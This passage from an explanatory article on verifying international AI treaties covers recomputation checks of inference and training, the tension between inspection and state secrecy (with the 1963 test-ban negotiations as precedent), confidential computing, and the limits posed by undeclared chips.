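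One commenter on Cankaya's draft doubted that whole data centers could work this way. The commenter argued that a single unrepeatable component would break exact recomputation, and that the burden of preventing this might drive serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that most inference software is already repeatable. The commenter accepted this but called training "the harder half".

Cankaya suggests verifying inference first, and testing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. A treaty that limits training would at first have to rely on weaker evidence that its main rule was being followed. Verifying inference would still help, because chips that spend all their time on inference can't be used for training.

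### Assurance and secrecy

The more a verifier can see, the more it can learn about things the agreement doesn't cover. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the records needed to check the size of a training run could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work.

Daley's historical example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also act as spies. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

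Daley fears that AI verification could fall into a vicious circle. A country that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. Better AI could make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same records, including records that the verifier stored years earlier. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected country check what the verifier collected and kept. Daley considers it still conjecture whether this can work against a determined government.

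Harack (2026) is more optimistic in *AI Verification*. Human inspectors remember what they see, but software can examine private data and release only an agreed result, and both sides can inspect the code beforehand. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated this with private data from more than one organization. Existing technology for this includes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that protects data during processing. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current versions are usually impractical for the largest models.

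Harack proposes protecting state secrets by recording hashes at the operator's site and running the checks in a neutral data center that both sides oversee. The verifier could also keep its tests secret, as in Shavit's scheme. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which Harack's article builds on, estimates that such a system could be possible within a few years of serious effort. Cankaya's sealed room serves the same purpose without moving the data off the operator's site, even in encrypted form.

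These designs protect weights and customer data well against theft, provided that the room where the checks take place is secure. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits from it could matter, because the verifier's own machines handle the operator's secrets there. The designs do less to limit what a verifier could infer from routine records. The number of hashes per hour would show roughly how busy a cluster was, and any part of the manifest that the operator shared would reveal its mix of work. Better technology also can't settle how much doubt is acceptable, so the choice between 300 checks a year and 300 a day is partly political, like the choice between three inspections and seven.

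Even 300 checks a day can't detect work on chips that have no taps. Cankaya accepts a commenter's objection that reliable chip tracking has to come first. If the operator with a million declared H100s had another 200,000 at undeclared sites, those could perform 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. That is about 7,000 times what the operator could hide on the declared chips while passing 300 checks a day.
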